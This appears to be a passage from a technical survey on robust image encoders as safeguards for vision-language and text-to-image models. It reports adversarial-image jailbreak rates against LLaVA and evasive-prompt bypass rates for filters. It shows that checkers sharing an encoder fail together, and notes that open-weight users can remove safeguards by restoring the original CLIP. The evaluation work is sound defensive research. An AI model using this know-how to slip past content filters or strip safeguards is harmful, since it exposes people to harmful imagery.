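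In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests along with an image. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. With an image altered by up to 16/255 to make LLaVA comply, the original encoder's count doubled to 24, while FARE's was 15. FARE removed most of the attacker's advantage but didn't stop LLaVA from complying with requests it already accepted. At 64/255, a much larger change than FARE was trained for, the counts were 36 and 23. Malik and colleagues likewise found that their robust models produced much less toxic text under attack, without any training for that purpose.

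A single loss could in principle train an encoder for both properties by keeping FARE's search for the worst small change but using the embedding of a safe version of the scene as the target. AdvUnlearn's adversarial training does something similar for text. None of the robust image encoders described here is trained with such a target.

### Filters that fail together with the model

Input filters can also miss evasive prompts. On the four evasive sets with Stable Diffusion v1.5, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues list an average attack success rate of 30.3% for OpenAI's filter, 27.9% for Latent Guard and 5.9% for GuardT2I, another prompt filter. Retrained encoders have lower rates, with 1.4% for AdvUnlearn, 0.9% for SAGE and 0.5% for DES. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because an attack on a filter counts as successful when the prompt gets through, whereas an attack on an encoder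 succeeds only if the picture shows nudity. Even with no safeguard, 22% of these prompts produced no nudity, but that is too few to explain the gap between most of the filters and the encoders. The list also omits how often each filter blocks harmless prompts.

Combining safeguards should help, but less so if they share an encoder. The SafeCLIP detector uses the output of LLaVA's own image encoder, and SafeGuider and InGuard use the generator's text embeddings. If an altered input gets a misleading embedding, the checker and the model both receive it. This is dangerous when the checker classifies the embedding as harmless but it still leads the model to a harmful result. That can happen because a checker usually uses a summary of the input, while the model uses more of the detail. An embedding that has lost its unsafe meaning altogether does no harm, because it gives the model nothing unsafe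 to work from.

Schlarmann and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models sharing an encoder can fail on the same inputs. They took images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, another assistant built on CLIP, and gave them to LLaVA. Although the two assistants have different language models, LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 on ordinary images to 25.5 on the altered ones. With a FARE encoder, LLaVA scored at least 108.8 on the same altered images. The experiment did not include a checker, but one that reads CLIP's embeddings could have the same weakness. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that people already use CLIP to filter datasets and detect explicit images, tasks in which every missed item matters.

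A short calculation shows how much a shared weakness costs. Suppose a service faces 1,000 evasive requests and has two checkers, each of which misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss $0.1\times0.1=1\%$, or 10 requests. Now suppose that 5% of the requests fool an encoder that both checkers use, so both always miss those. On the other 95%, the checkers make independent errors at a rate $m$. For each to miss 10% overall, $0.05+0.95\,m=0.10$, so $m\approx0.053$. The share that both miss is then

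$$0.05+0.95\,m^2\approx0.053,$$

or 53 requests, five times as many as before. A third checker with the same encoder and the same error rates would reduce this only to about 50, because no number of such checkers can catch the requests that fool the encoder. A third checker with a 10% miss rate and fully independent errors would reduce it to about 5.

Real filters fall between these cases. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the errors of the prompt and image layers were close to independent, but people deliberately searching for requests that fool both could find them. Stable Diffusion's checker and generator both depend on CLIP, but the checker uses the image encoder and the generator uses the text encoder. The checker's errors should therefore be less closely tied to the generator's than those of a classifier that reads the same text embeddings as the generator.

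### Who can remove each safeguard

All these tests assume that the attacker can't switch the safeguard off. That holds for a hosted service, where users send requests and the operator runs the encoder, generator and filters, but not for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

Separate filters and classifiers that read embeddings are the easiest safeguards to leave out, because the generator works without them. A retrained encoder is only slightly harder to remove. A user can put the original CLIP encoder back, because it is public and retraining did not change the U-Net.

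A user can undo a change to the generator's weights if the original weights are public, as they are for Stable Diffusion v1.4. This would be harder if the developer had never released an unedited version. An encoder could also be harder to replace if the rest of the system had been trained to work with it and its embeddings were far from CLIP's. The original CLIP would then no longer work with the rest of the system, though a user could still retrain the parts that connect to the encoder.

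For open models, an attack success rate applies only to copies whose owners keep the safeguard. Someone who runs a private copy and wants harmful pictures can remove the safeguard instead of writing an evasive prompt. The safeguard can still protect people who don't want such pictures, including those whose innocent prompts would otherwise produce them, and the users of any service that keeps it in place.
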